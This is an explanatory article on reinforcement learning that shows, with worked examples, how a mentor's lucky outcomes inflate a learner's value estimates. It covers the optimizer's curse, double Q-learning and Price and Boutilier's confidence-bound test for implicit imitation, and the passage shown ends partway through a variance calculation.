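# How lucky outcomes in demonstrations inflate a learner's value estimates, and how confidence bounds guard against it

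## Values, demonstrations and confidence bounds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Trial and error is slow, so many learners also watch another agent, called the mentor, and use what they see. Here, as in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011; first published in 2003), a mentor may be unwilling to teach or unaware that it is being watched.

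When chance affects results, a mentor that wins a few times by luck can have the same short record as one with a good method. A learner that takes this record at face value will overrate the lucky mentor's behaviour. One common guard is to judge behaviour by a deliberately low estimate, which rises towards the plain average as observations accumulate.

### States, rewards and values

The standard description of a task of this kind is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the learner can be in, such as the squares of a maze), a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Price and Boutilier write Pr(s, a, t) for the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state t. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. If more than one of them is above zero, the same action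 in the same state can lead to different results by chance, and the environment is stochastic. The term "Markov", after the Russian mathematician, means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the discounted rewards that follow, where "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. The value of an action in a state is the expected sum of discounted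 rewards from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards.

When the learner knows the probabilities, it can find the values of the best policy by starting from any guess and improving it with an update called the Bellman backup:

V_new(s) = R(s) + γ × max_a Σ_t Pr(s, a, t) × V_old(t)

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, and V_old(t) is the current estimate of the value of a possible next state t. The sum Σ_t over all possible next states gives the average value of the state that action a leads to, and max_a selects the highest of these averages. Suppose a state has no reward, γ is 0.9, and the learner has two actions there. One always leads to a state worth 10. The other is equally likely to lead to a state worth 30 or a state worth 0, which averages 15. The backup sets the original state's value to 0.9 × 15 = 13.5.

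Each round of backups over all states shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds bring it below a tenth of its original size. This guarantee assumes the learner knows the true probabilities. If the learner wrongly believes that the second action reaches the state worth 30 with probability 2/3, the backup yields 18 instead of the correct 13.5. This overestimation (an estimated value above the true one) spreads to earlier states. A state that leads here for certain now gets 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 instead of 12.15, and the error continues back along the path. Taking the maximum also introduces maximisation bias, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

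Most learners do not know the probabilities. They can estimate the probabilities from the transitions they see and run backups on the estimates, or they can skip the probabilities and average the discounted rewards that followed each state. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that these averages are noisy because each is computed from long sums of random rewards.

### Three uses of a demonstration

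A learner can copy the mentor's actions, learn from them how the environment behaves, or learn what the states along the way are worth. Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* draws the same distinction, listing the policy, the model of the dynamics and the value function as things a demonstration can supply in advance. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) divides the techniques into matching functions, dynamics models and plans. Schaal's division is more useful for tracing an inflated value because it treats values as a separate category.

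Copying the mentor's actions is called behaviour cloning. The learner records which action the mentor took in each state it visited and fits a policy that makes the same choices, which requires no rewards. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) describe imitation as a central method in robotics and in the training of language models, where a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

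A cloned policy contains no value estimates for lucky outcomes to inflate, but it can still include a bad gamble. Cloning copies the mentor's choice without checking whether the gamble has a good average outcome. If the mentor overrates the gamble, or gets a reward from it that the learner will not get, the clone will still take it. Price and Boutilier object to cloning because it assumes that the learner and mentor have the same rewards and abilities. Cloning also requires the learner to see the mentor's actions, and in their setting the learner sees only the states that the mentor passes through.

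Price and Boutilier therefore have the learner build a mentor model, an estimate of where the mentor's behaviour leads from each state. The learner combines this model with its own rewards, so a mentor with different aims can still be useful. It computes values with a variant of the Bellman backup that includes the mentor's unidentified action among the options. If the mentor rarely visits a state and happens to do well there, the model overstates the chance of the good result, and the backup then inflates the state's value.

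When a learner estimates values by averaging the rewards a mentor obtained, a lucky reward directly raises the estimate. Viano and colleagues instead study learners that never see rewards and infer a value function from the mentor's choices alone. A lucky reward cannot directly affect these estimates, but a mentor's mistaken preference can.

The other two uses of demonstrations are open to luck, but copying has limits too. Schaal compared the three on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the learner had to swing it back and forth to build momentum. With a policy taken from five successful demonstrations, the learner could swing the pendulum up at once, but it took as long as a beginner to learn to balance it at the top. Supplying the value function in advance brought no lasting gain either, which Schaal attributed to the demonstrations covering only a small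 part of the state space. A model of the dynamics made a large difference when the learner used it to practise, running five imagined trials after every real one. It then needed only two or three real trials. On a physical robot arm that balanced a pole, a model learned from a 30-second demonstration cut the training from about 10–20 trials to one. Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, likewise found that a robot arm could not swing up a pendulum by mimicking the demonstrated motion, but could by planning with a learned model and reward function.

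That is a good argument for learning models, but the simulated pendulum was deterministic, so one observation of a transition was as informative as a hundred. In a stochastic environment, a model's accuracy depends on how many observations it is based on.

### Probabilities from counts

The simplest estimate of a probability is a relative frequency. If the learner has seen action a taken C(s, a) times in state s, and C(s, a, t) of those occasions ended in state t, its estimate of Pr(s, a, t) is C(s, a, t) / C(s, a). The learner estimates a mentor's transitions in the same way, but it counts only how often the mentor moved from s to each next state, because it doesn't know which actions the mentor took.

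Three observations make a poor estimate. If a sticking door opens on half of all attempts, three attempts can only give a frequency of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the estimate is wrong by at least 1/6. One time in eight, the door opens on all three attempts and the learner concludes that it always opens. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far estimates scatter around the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an event of probability p and n attempts. For the door, it falls from 0.29 after three attempts to 0.029 after three hundred, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise.

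A learner can soften these extremes by starting from a prior, which represents its beliefs before it sees any data. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the chances of several outcomes (called a beta distribution when there are only two). The learner gives each outcome a "prior count", as if it had already seen that outcome a few times, and adds the real counts to it. The estimated probability of an outcome is its total count divided by the total of all counts. With a prior count of 1 each for "opens" and "stays shut", three openings in three attempts give "opens" an estimated probability of 4/5, whereas the plain frequency is 1. Three hundred openings in three hundred attempts give 301/302, so the prior then has little effect. Price and Boutilier adopt this method partly because it generally does not assign zero probability to an outcome just because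 nobody has seen it yet.

The prior itself can bias the estimates. Suppose an outcome's true probability is one in a hundred. With the same even prior counts, the learner initially estimates it at one half, and still estimates it at one fifth after three attempts in which the outcome doesn't occur. If that outcome is a prize, the learner overrates the action even without any lucky results.

A Dirichlet distribution also measures how uncertain its estimate is. For two outcomes with total counts α and β (prior counts included), the standard deviation is the square root of αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)). Counts of 4 and 1 give an estimate of 0.8, as do counts of 400 and 100, so a learner that uses only the estimate cannot distinguish the two cases. The standard deviation is 0.16 in the first case and 0.018 in the second.

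### Lower confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a margin for uncertainty. The margin is wide enough that the true value lies above the bound with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. Choosing by this bound instead of by the mean is called pessimism. The size of the margin usually comes from one of two theorems.

Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution that has a mean and a variance. At least 1 − 1/k² of the distribution lies within k standard deviations of the mean, which is at least 75 per cent for k = 2 and at least 89 per cent for k = 3. Price and Boutilier use it because Dirichlet distributions with small counts are far from the bell curve, so the usual tables do not apply. For the door with counts of 4 and 1, the estimate is 0.8 and two standard deviations come to 0.33. The lower bound is therefore 0.47, and the chance that the true probability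 lies below it is at most 25 per cent. An exact calculation puts that chance at 5 per cent. Chebyshev's inequality is often this loose because it assumes nothing about the distribution's shape.

Hoeffding's inequality needs no variance, only a range. Suppose that n independent outcomes come from the same distribution and all lie between a and b. The probability that their average exceeds the true mean by ε or more is then at most e^(−2nε²/(b − a)²). *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) gives the two-sided form, which doubles this figure to cover errors in both directions. Set the one-sided figure equal to a tolerated failure probability δ, solve for ε, and the lower bound follows:

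lower bound = average − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For outcomes between 0 and 1, this is the bound in *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2018). A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, in which the learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses the term "confidence radius" for such a margin. If opening the door counts as 1, failing counts as 0, and δ is 0.05, the margin after three attempts is 0.71, so even if all three succeed, the lower bound is only 0.29. After three hundred attempts, the margin is 0.07. If payoffs range from 0 to 20 instead, each margin is twenty times as wide, 14.1 after three attempts and 1.4 after three hundred.

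The 95 per cent means slightly different things in these two calculations. With Hoeffding's inequality, it means that if many learners each gathered their own data and computed the bound, at most one in twenty would get a bound above the true value. With Chebyshev's inequality, applied to a Dirichlet distribution, it is how confident one learner should be in the bound given its data and prior, so the bound is unreliable if the prior is bad.

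Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the number of observations is fixed in advance. A mentor that repeats an action after a win and drops it after a loss breaks this condition, because the count then depends on the results. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) addresses the same problem for a learner's own choices by bounding the error at every possible sample size and adding up the failure probabilities. This widens the margin of error. If a total failure probability of 5 per cent is split equally across sample sizes from 1 to 100, each size gets 0.05 per cent, and the margin at 100 observations grows from 0.12 to 0.19. At three observations the margin exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information.

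Suppose a learner must choose between option A, which it knows is worth 5, and option B, which its mentor takes. Option B yields 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, but the learner does not know these odds and must judge B from the mentor's results alone.

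## How a few lucky trials raise a learner's estimate

Option B is worth 20 × 0.1 = 2, less than half of A's 5, so the learner should take A. If the learner watches the mentor try B three times and averages the payoffs, its estimate will be one of four values, depending on how many of the tries pay off.

| Wins in three trials | Chance | Estimate of B | Learner picks | Larger estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
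| 0 | 72.9% | 0 | A | 5 |
| 1 | 24.3% | 6.67 | B | 6.67 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 13.33 | B | 13.33 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 20 | B | 20 |

A single win puts B ahead, and the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent. The estimate of B is unbiased, because the four possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average exactly 2, its true value. But the learner values the choice at the larger of its two estimates, which averages 5.65 instead of the correct 5. When B is ahead, its estimate averages 7.4.

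The learner also earns less than it could. It gets 5 when it picks A and an average of 2 when it picks B, so it averages 4.19 overall, compared with the 5.65 it expects.

After ten trials, B needs at least three wins to overtake A, which happens 7.0 per cent of the time. The larger of the two estimates averages 5.10, and the learner earns 4.79 on average. After a hundred trials, the chance that B looks better is about four in a million. This chance does not fall steadily, though. It is 10 per cent after one trial, 19 after two and 27.1 after three, then drops to 5.2 after four, because one win in four gives an estimate of exactly 5, which only ties with A. The average of the larger estimate never rises with more trials, and goes from 6.5 to 6.05, 5.65 and 5.28 over the first four.

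### Why the largest estimate tends to be too high

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Suppose a learner has estimates X₁ to X_M of M options, and each X_i is unbiased, so that its expected value is the option's true value μ_i. Whatever data the learner happens to see, the largest estimate is at least as large as any one of them:

max_j X_j ≥ X_i

Averaging both sides over all the data the learner might have seen gives E[max_j X_j] ≥ μ_i. This holds for every option, including the best one, so

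E[max_j X_j] ≥ max_i μ_i

The two sides are equal only if no other option ever gets a higher estimate than the best one. In the example, B's estimate exceeds A's in 27.1 per cent of cases. The bias is the average excess over all cases, counting zero when B's estimate is not higher: 0.243 × 1.67 + 0.027 × 8.33 + 0.001 × 15 = 0.645.

Low estimates do not cancel the high ones. After three losses the learner puts B at 0, which is 2 too low, but the maximum is still 5, as it would be for any estimate of B below 5. Price and Boutilier make the same point about their mentor model: if the model undervalues the mentor's action, the learner falls back on an ordinary Bellman backup. An underestimate would matter if B were the better option. If B won half the time, it would be worth 10, but one time in eight the mentor would lose all three trials and the learner would miss the better choice. Even then,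 the learner would do no worse than if it had never seen the mentor.

The bias is older than reinforcement learning. When several firms bid for a contract and each misjudges the cost, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and may lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the equivalent problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the chosen project should, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

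The problem fades slowly as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures in the original paper that had understated the problem. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. The average disappointment, meaning the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first printed. For the learner with three trials of B, the same measure is 5.65 − 4.19 = 1.46.

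Gelman stresses in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes valuations too optimistic but does not mean that the decisions are bad. That is true when the estimates are equally noisy and the analyst has no other way to tell the options apart, since picking the highest estimate is then still the best available rule. It is less true of the running example, where all the noise is in the estimate of B, so the learner both overvalues its choice and chooses badly.

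Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with a prior before comparing them. Suppose the learner starts with prior counts of 1 win and 9 losses for B. One win in three trials then gives a win probability of 2/13 and an estimate of 3.1, so the learner stays with A. It would switch to B only after three wins in three trials, which would give an estimate of 6.2. The adjustment works this well because the prior happens to be right about B.

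### How backups spread the error

Backups carry an inflated value to earlier states, where it can change the learner's decisions even if the mentor had no luck there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a route that leads to the choice between A and B one step later is worth 4.5. After one win in three trials it appears to be worth 6.0, so the learner will choose it over a route worth 5.

Discounting shrinks an error as it passes back to earlier states, but each earlier state where the learner chooses between noisy estimates adds a new one. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) worked out how large these errors can get in Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the highest-rated next action.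 Thrun and Schwartz studied learners that store their estimates in an approximate form, such as a neural network, which introduces errors even if the environment is deterministic.

They assumed that each error was equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. If a state has n equally good actions, a single update is then too high on average by

c = γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 0.06. But the next update starts from estimates that are already inflated, so if every state along the way has equally good actions, the error grows towards 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6, six times the largest error in any single estimate.

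Small errors matter because discounting leaves little difference between the values of neighbouring states far from a reward. For a path of 60 steps with five actions at each and a final reward of 1, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that the learner should be expected to fail unless ε is below about 0.0094. They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. Even with the best approximation method, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the weaker methods, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

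Overestimates and underestimates also behave differently during learning. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) splits the error of Q-learning into positive and negative parts and derives a separate bound on how fast each shrinks. The bound for negative errors is tighter because the maximisation step can amplify positive ones. This evidence is indirect, as Lee acknowledges, because a difference between two upper bounds need not show up in every run.

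### Separating the choice from the valuation

Van Hasselt (2010) showed in *Double Q-learning* that randomness in the environment alone can cause large overestimates, even without approximation. His learner played roulette, choosing between 170 different $1 bets and walking away. Nearly all the bets lose 5.3 cents on average, so walking away, worth $0, is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that declined more slowly, the estimates fell to about $9.60.

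Van Hasselt solved this by dividing the data between two sets of estimates. One set picks the action that looks best, and the other supplies its value. A lucky result in the first set can still cause a bad choice, but it no longer inflates the estimated value of that choice, because the second set comes from different trials. If a* is the action the first set picks, the second set's estimate of it has the expected value μ_a*, which cannot exceed the value of the best action, so the bias is zero or negative.

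In the running example, this method would use three trials of B to choose an action and another three to value that choice. The average valuation is 0.729 × 5 + 0.271 × 2 = 4.19, which equals the learner's average earnings. The learner no longer overestimates on average, but it still picks B in 27.1 per cent of cases. The double estimator corrects the value used in the backup but does not change the choice at that state. In a longer task, more accurate values can still improve the choices at earlier states. In van Hasselt's small grid world with random rewards, double Q-learning found much better policies than Q-learning, even though its estimate for the starting state was not much more accurate.

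Overestimation remains common in current systems. Double DQN, a widely used neural-network version of the idea, relies on a delayed copy of its own network as the second estimator, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of estimates, each on the other's valuations, reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Two fully separate networks lowered the estimates further, often below the true values, but improved the overall score less, by 23 per cent over Double DQN compared with 31 per cent for two estimators that shared most of a network.

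A penalty for uncertainty is closer to a lower confidence bound. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, trained several value estimators, took the lowest estimate, and subtracted a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation. On six simulated walking and movement tasks, this raised the average return of two standard algorithms by 18.5 and 18.8 per cent. These gains are for the best of four penalty sizes, and the scores average the best result from each run, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

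### Why an error about the mentor lasts

A learner that overrates one of its own actions will tend to choose it, and the disappointing results then lower the estimate. The roulette experiment shows that this correction can be very slow when inflated values feed back into the updates. Still, the learner can collect the evidence it needs by repeating the action, whereas it cannot make a mentor repeat a trial.

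Price and Boutilier's augmented backup, a variant of the Bellman backup, has a separate entry for the mentor's action. Suppose the learner takes option B itself 300 times and finds it is worth about 2. Those trials correct the learner's model of its own action, but the mentor model still reflects one win in three, so the mentor's entry stays at 6.67 and continues to set the value of the state. The learner could combine the two records if it knew they described the same action, but it cannot observe which action the mentor took.

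The error may therefore last a long time, until the mentor returns to that state. A competent mentor mostly keeps to a few good paths, so it often has little reason to revisit the states with the shortest records. This is why Price and Boutilier added their confidence test, which lets the learner rely on its own record when that record is longer.

### Several mentors

With more mentors, it is more likely that at least one gets lucky. Suppose five mentors each take a different option, each option has the same odds as B, and the learner sees three trials of each. The chance that at least one option looks better than A is 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79.4 per cent. On average, the highest estimate among all six options, including A, is 7.24, but the learner earns only 2.62.

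The same thing happens if all five mentors take option B itself and the learner keeps a separate estimate for each. Splitting the trials this way makes them much more misleading than combining all fifteen into one estimate, where B would need four wins to overtake A and would have only a 5.6 per cent chance of getting them.

Price and Boutilier's extension to several mentors keeps each mentor's samples separate. At each state, the learner picks the mentor with the highest estimated value and compares that mentor with its own model. Price and Boutilier recognised that the choice between mentors should also take confidence into account, but left this out of their experiments for simplicity. The learner can therefore pick a mentor with a short, lucky record over one with a lower but more reliable estimate. If it then rejects the lucky mentor for lack of evidence, it doesn't use the more reliable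 one either.

How fast the bias grows with the number of options depends on the noise. *QSIM* (2026), which deals with teams of learners whose joint actions multiply quickly, gives σ√(2 ln M) as an upper bound on the bias for M equally good options whose estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Going from 5 options to 500 only raises the bound from 1.8σ to 3.5σ. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound for Q-learning on a simple bandit problem, which also rises with the variance and the number of actions. After three trials, the estimate of B has a standard deviation of 3.5, so even a modest multiple of σ is large next to A's value of 5. More trials per mentor reduce σ.

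### What a confidence bound can correct

A short, lucky record is only one reason a learner might overrate a mentor's option. The learner may also have started with a misleading prior, someone may have chosen the demonstrations because they succeeded, or the mentor may be able to do something the learner cannot. These cases can produce similar estimates, but a confidence bound helps with some more than others.

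A lower confidence bound helps most when the record is short. With the Hoeffding margin of 14.1 for three trials, one win has a lower bound of −7.5 and two wins have a lower bound of −0.8, so the learner stays with A in both cases. Three wins have a lower bound of 5.9 and would still mislead the learner, but this happens only 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent without the margin.

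With five mentors, the learner uses five bounds. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 25 per cent. Lowering each bound's chance to 1 per cent keeps the overall chance to at most 5 per cent, but it widens the margin to 17.5. With that margin, even a mentor's option that wins all three of its trials does not rank ahead of A.

The bound guards against a misleading prior only if the prior is weak. With prior counts of one win and one loss, the learner values B at 10 before the mentor has tried it. The standard deviation of that estimate is 5.8, so a lower bound two standard deviations down is −1.5, and the learner rejects B. With prior counts of ten and ten, the estimate is still 10, but the standard deviation is 2.2 and the lower bound is 5.6, so the learner would choose B without having seen a trial. Observations would eventually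 correct this, but the learner gets none at a state the mentor never visits.

Selecting trials for success is worse, because more data does not correct the estimate. If the learner sees only the trials that B wins, every payoff it records is 20. Three such trials give a lower bound of 5.9, and three hundred give 18.6. The interval narrows around 20 while the true value remains 2, so the learner becomes more confident in the wrong answer. If it sees every win but only one in nine losses, half the trials it sees are wins and its estimate settles at 10, which is still too high. To correct this, the learner needs to know how the trials were selected. If it knew that each loss had a one-in-nine chance of appearing, it could count each loss it sees nine times and recover the true odds.

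A confidence bound also doesn't show that the mentor has abilities the learner lacks. Suppose a stronger mentor wins half of its attempts at B, while the learner would win one in ten. After 300 trials, the mentor's average payoff is about 10 and the lower bound is about 8.6. Both figures are sound for the mentor, but the learner would average only 2. The augmented backup assumes that the learner has an action with the same outcome probabilities as the mentor's, and further observations of the mentor cannot test that assumption. To test it, the learner has to compare the mentor's outcomes with those of its own actions.

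## Price and Boutilier's imitating learner and its confidence test

The learner in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Price and Boutilier, 1999) has every action that its mentor has. In their 2003 article, Price and Boutilier assume only that, in each state, the learner has at least one action with the same outcome probabilities as the action the mentor takes there. They add a separate feasibility test for mentors that break this assumption by taking actions the learner cannot match.

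### What the learner knows

The learner and its mentor move through the same states without affecting each other. The learner can always see which state the mentor is in, but it can't see the mentor's actions and often can't infer them. In a noisy grid world, for example, agents step between square cells and sometimes move in an unintended direction. If the mentor tries to go north but slips east, the learner sees only the step east.

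The learner knows its own reward for every state, including states it has never visited. Price and Boutilier believe this is the more common situation in practice, because a designer can often specify what counts as success without knowing how the environment will respond. The learner then has to estimate only the transition probabilities, so luck can mislead it only through those estimates. In the running example, the learner knows that option B can lead to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0, but must estimate from the mentor's record how often it leads to each.

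### The augmented backup

The learner builds the mentor model, Pr_m(s, t), by counting the mentor's moves from each state s to each next state t and adding a Dirichlet prior. The learner keeps a separate model, Pr_o(s, a, t), for each of its own actions (the "o" stands for "observer"). The augmented backup uses both:

V(s) = R_o(s) + γ × max{ max_a Σ_t Pr_o(s, a, t) V(t), Σ_t Pr_m(s, t) V(t) }

This is the ordinary Bellman backup with one more term in the maximum, the average value of the states that the mentor's action leads to. If the mentor takes different actions in the same state, the model averages over them, and the average value cannot be higher than that of the best action.

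If the learner knew the exact probabilities, the extra entry would change nothing, because the mentor's action is also one of the learner's. The entry matters early on, when the learner's own models are poor. A learner with four actions divides its visits to a state among them, while a mentor with a fixed policy takes the same action every time. After forty visits each, the learner has about ten observations per action and the mentor model has forty. The learner also starts with the same uniform prior for every untried action, so it has no basis in its own models for preferring one to another.

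Price and Boutilier built the augmented backup into prioritised sweeping, a method Moore and Atkeson published in 1993. After each new observation, prioritised sweeping runs a fixed number of backups, starting with the states whose values are likely to change most. The imitating learner does this after each of its own steps and after each step it sees the mentor take. Value estimates therefore spread back along the mentor's path before the learner has gone there, and estimates inflated by a lucky outcome spread just as fast.

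### Finding the mentor's action

Value estimates alone don't tell the learner how to act. Most of the time it takes the action that looks best, and it takes a random action with a probability that shrinks over time. If the mentor's entry has the highest value, the best action is the mentor's, which the learner cannot identify. It therefore picks the action of its own whose estimated outcomes most resemble the mentor's:

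κ(s) = argmin_a { −Σ_t Pr_o(s, a, t) log Pr_m(s, t) }

Price and Boutilier describe this as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula omits a term of the full divergence, Σ_t Pr_o(s, a, t) log Pr_o(s, a, t), which differs between actions and so can change the choice. If the mentor's action leads to one state 90 per cent of the time and to another 10 per cent, the formula gives 0.33 for an identical action and 0.11 for an action that always leads to the first state, so the learner would wrongly pick the second action. The full divergence is 0 for the identical action and 0.11 for the other.

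The omission probably did little harm in Price and Boutilier's experiments. All four moves in their grids are equally noisy, so away from obstacles the missing term is the same for each. A larger problem is that the learner's own models are poor at first, so it may try the wrong action for some time. Price and Boutilier rely on random exploration to correct this. They also warn that the comparison can mislead when the mentor varies its actions.

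### How the mentor's entry becomes too high

The mentor's entry is least reliable in states the mentor rarely or never visits. In 1999 Price and Boutilier attributed the resulting overestimation partly to the augmented backup, which takes the maximum of mean values that carry no information about reliability.

Price and Boutilier considered underestimates harmless, because the learner then falls back on an ordinary backup. In a footnote to *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* (2001), they went further and claimed that augmented backups cannot cause underestimation at all. For a given set of next-state values, this is true in the sense that an extra entry can never lower a maximum.

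### The confidence test, line by line

The test replaces the plain maximum with a comparison of lower bounds. At a state s, the learner goes through these steps:

1. It finds a*, the action of its own with the highest mean value, and computes that value, V_o(s).
2. It computes V_m(s), the value of the mentor's action, from the mentor model.
3. For each possible next state t, it works out the variance of the estimated transition probability, σ²_model(t), from the Dirichlet counts. It does this for a* and for the mentor.
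4. It turns these variances into a variance for each value: σ² = γ² Σ_t σ²_model(t) V(t)².
5. It subtracts c standard deviations from each value, which gives the lower bounds V_o⁻ = V_o − cσ_o and V_m⁻ = V_m − cσ_m.
6. If V_o⁻ is greater than V_m⁻, it sets V(s) to V_o(s). Otherwise it sets V(s) to V_m(s), so a tie goes to the mentor.

The constant c sets how cautious the learner is. Price and Boutilier took the idea for the confidence test from Kaelbling's 1993 interval estimation method and present it as an approximation. A full Bayesian treatment would use the whole distribution of possible values, but that distribution has no simple formula for small counts. Price and Boutilier later developed a Bayesian learner in *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*.

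In the last step, the learner stores the mean of the winning model. It uses the lower bounds only to decide which of the two sources of information to trust, so the test does not lower an estimate that passes it.

In the running example, suppose that A has the highest mean among the learner's own actions and is known to be worth exactly 5, and that we ignore the discount. For B, the learner starts with prior counts of one win and one loss. If the mentor then wins one of three trials, the counts are 2 and 3, so the estimated chance of a win is 0.4 and B has a mean value of 8. The standard deviation of the estimated chance is √(6/150) = 0.2, so the standard deviation of B's value is 0.2 × 20 = 4. With c = 1, B's lower bound is 8 − 4 = 4. This is less than A's value of 5, so the learner rejects B.

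| Wins in three trials | Chance | Mean value of B | Standard deviation | Lower bound, c = 1 | Value stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | 4 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 24.3% | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 12 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 16 |

Without the test, a single win for B would be enough to mislead the learner, as with plain averages. The test raises this to two wins, which cuts the chance that the learner prefers B from 27.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent and raises its average earnings from 4.19 to 4.92, out of a possible 5.

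The test lowers the average stored value from 5.93 to 5.20, which is still too high. Storing the lower bound whenever B passes the test would lower the average to 5.09. The difference is small because B rarely passes. When B does pass, with two wins, earlier states receive a value of 12 for a choice that is worth 5.

### Side effects of the gate

The test can also lower a value estimate, because the learner compares lower bounds but stores a mean. Suppose the learner has tried one of its own actions three times and once reached a state worth 20, giving the action a mean value of 8 and a lower bound of 4. The mentor's action reliably leads to a state worth 5. Its lower bound is higher, so the learner stores 5 instead of the 8 that an ordinary backup would store. If the learner's action really succeeds half the time and is worth 10, watching the mentor has made the underestimate worse. The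 claim that underestimates are harmless therefore holds for the augmented equation, but not for the algorithm with the test added.

This error is easier to correct than an inflated mentor entry, because the learner can gather the missing evidence itself. One more success would raise its action's mean to 10 and its lower bound to 6.2, and the learner would then prefer that action. But for now it prefers the mentor's action in that state, so it may not try its own again until it takes a random exploratory step.

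Choosing a* by its mean in the first step causes another oddity. Suppose the learner has an untried action that could lead to the states worth 20 and 0, with a prior count of one for each. This action has a mean of 10 and a lower bound of 4.2. The learner compares this action, instead of A, with the mentor's option, even though A has a lower bound of 5. If the mentor's option has a lower bound of 4.5, it now wins, although it would have lost to A. If the mentor's option is B after one win in three, it loses, and the learner stores a value of 10 based on an action nobody has tried. Ordinary exploration should remove this optimism, since the learner can try the action.

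### The variance of a probability

The variance of a Dirichlet estimate is again αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)), with β now covering every outcome except the one in question. *Rapid Scaling of Compositional Uncertainty from Sample to Population Levels* (2025), a paper on estimating proportions, gives the same variance as π(1 − π)/(λ + 1), where π is the outcome's expected share and λ is the total count.

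The formula in the 2003 article by Price and Boutilier seems to read differently:

(α + β) / ((α + β)² + (α + β + 1))

This formula cannot be the variance of a Dirichlet distribution, because it depends only on the total count and so gives the same answer for counts of 2 and 3 as for counts of 4 and 1. For a total of 5 it gives 0.161, but the correct variance for counts of 2 and 3 is 0.04. The formula therefore makes the standard deviation 0.40 instead of 0.20, which reduces B's lower bound after one win in three from 4 to about 0.

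The printed formula is most likely a misprint, since the accompanying text refers to the variance of a Dirichlet distribution. It is unclear whether the experiments used the printed formula or the standard one, and the 1999 paper describes the test only in words. The printed formula would make the learner more cautious than its value of c suggests. The standard deviation would be about twice as large as it should be for an outcome with probability one half, and about ten times as large as it should be for an outcome with probability 1 in 100 and a total count of 100.

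### The variance of a value

Even with the correct Dirichlet variance, the fourth step of the test would still be wrong, because it adds up the contributions of the possible next states as if their probabilities varied independently. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if one is higher than estimated, others must be lower. The formula leaves out the covariance, which measures this joint variation and is negative here.

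In the running example the omission makes no difference, because the losing outcome is worth 0 and contributes nothing. Now add 100 to every value, so that B leads to states worth 120 and 100 and A is worth 105. The learner is exactly as uncertain about B as before, since B's value is still 100 plus 20 times the chance of a win, and the standard deviation is still 4. The formula gives a different answer:

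√(0.04 × 120² + 0.04 × 100²) = √976 ≈ 31

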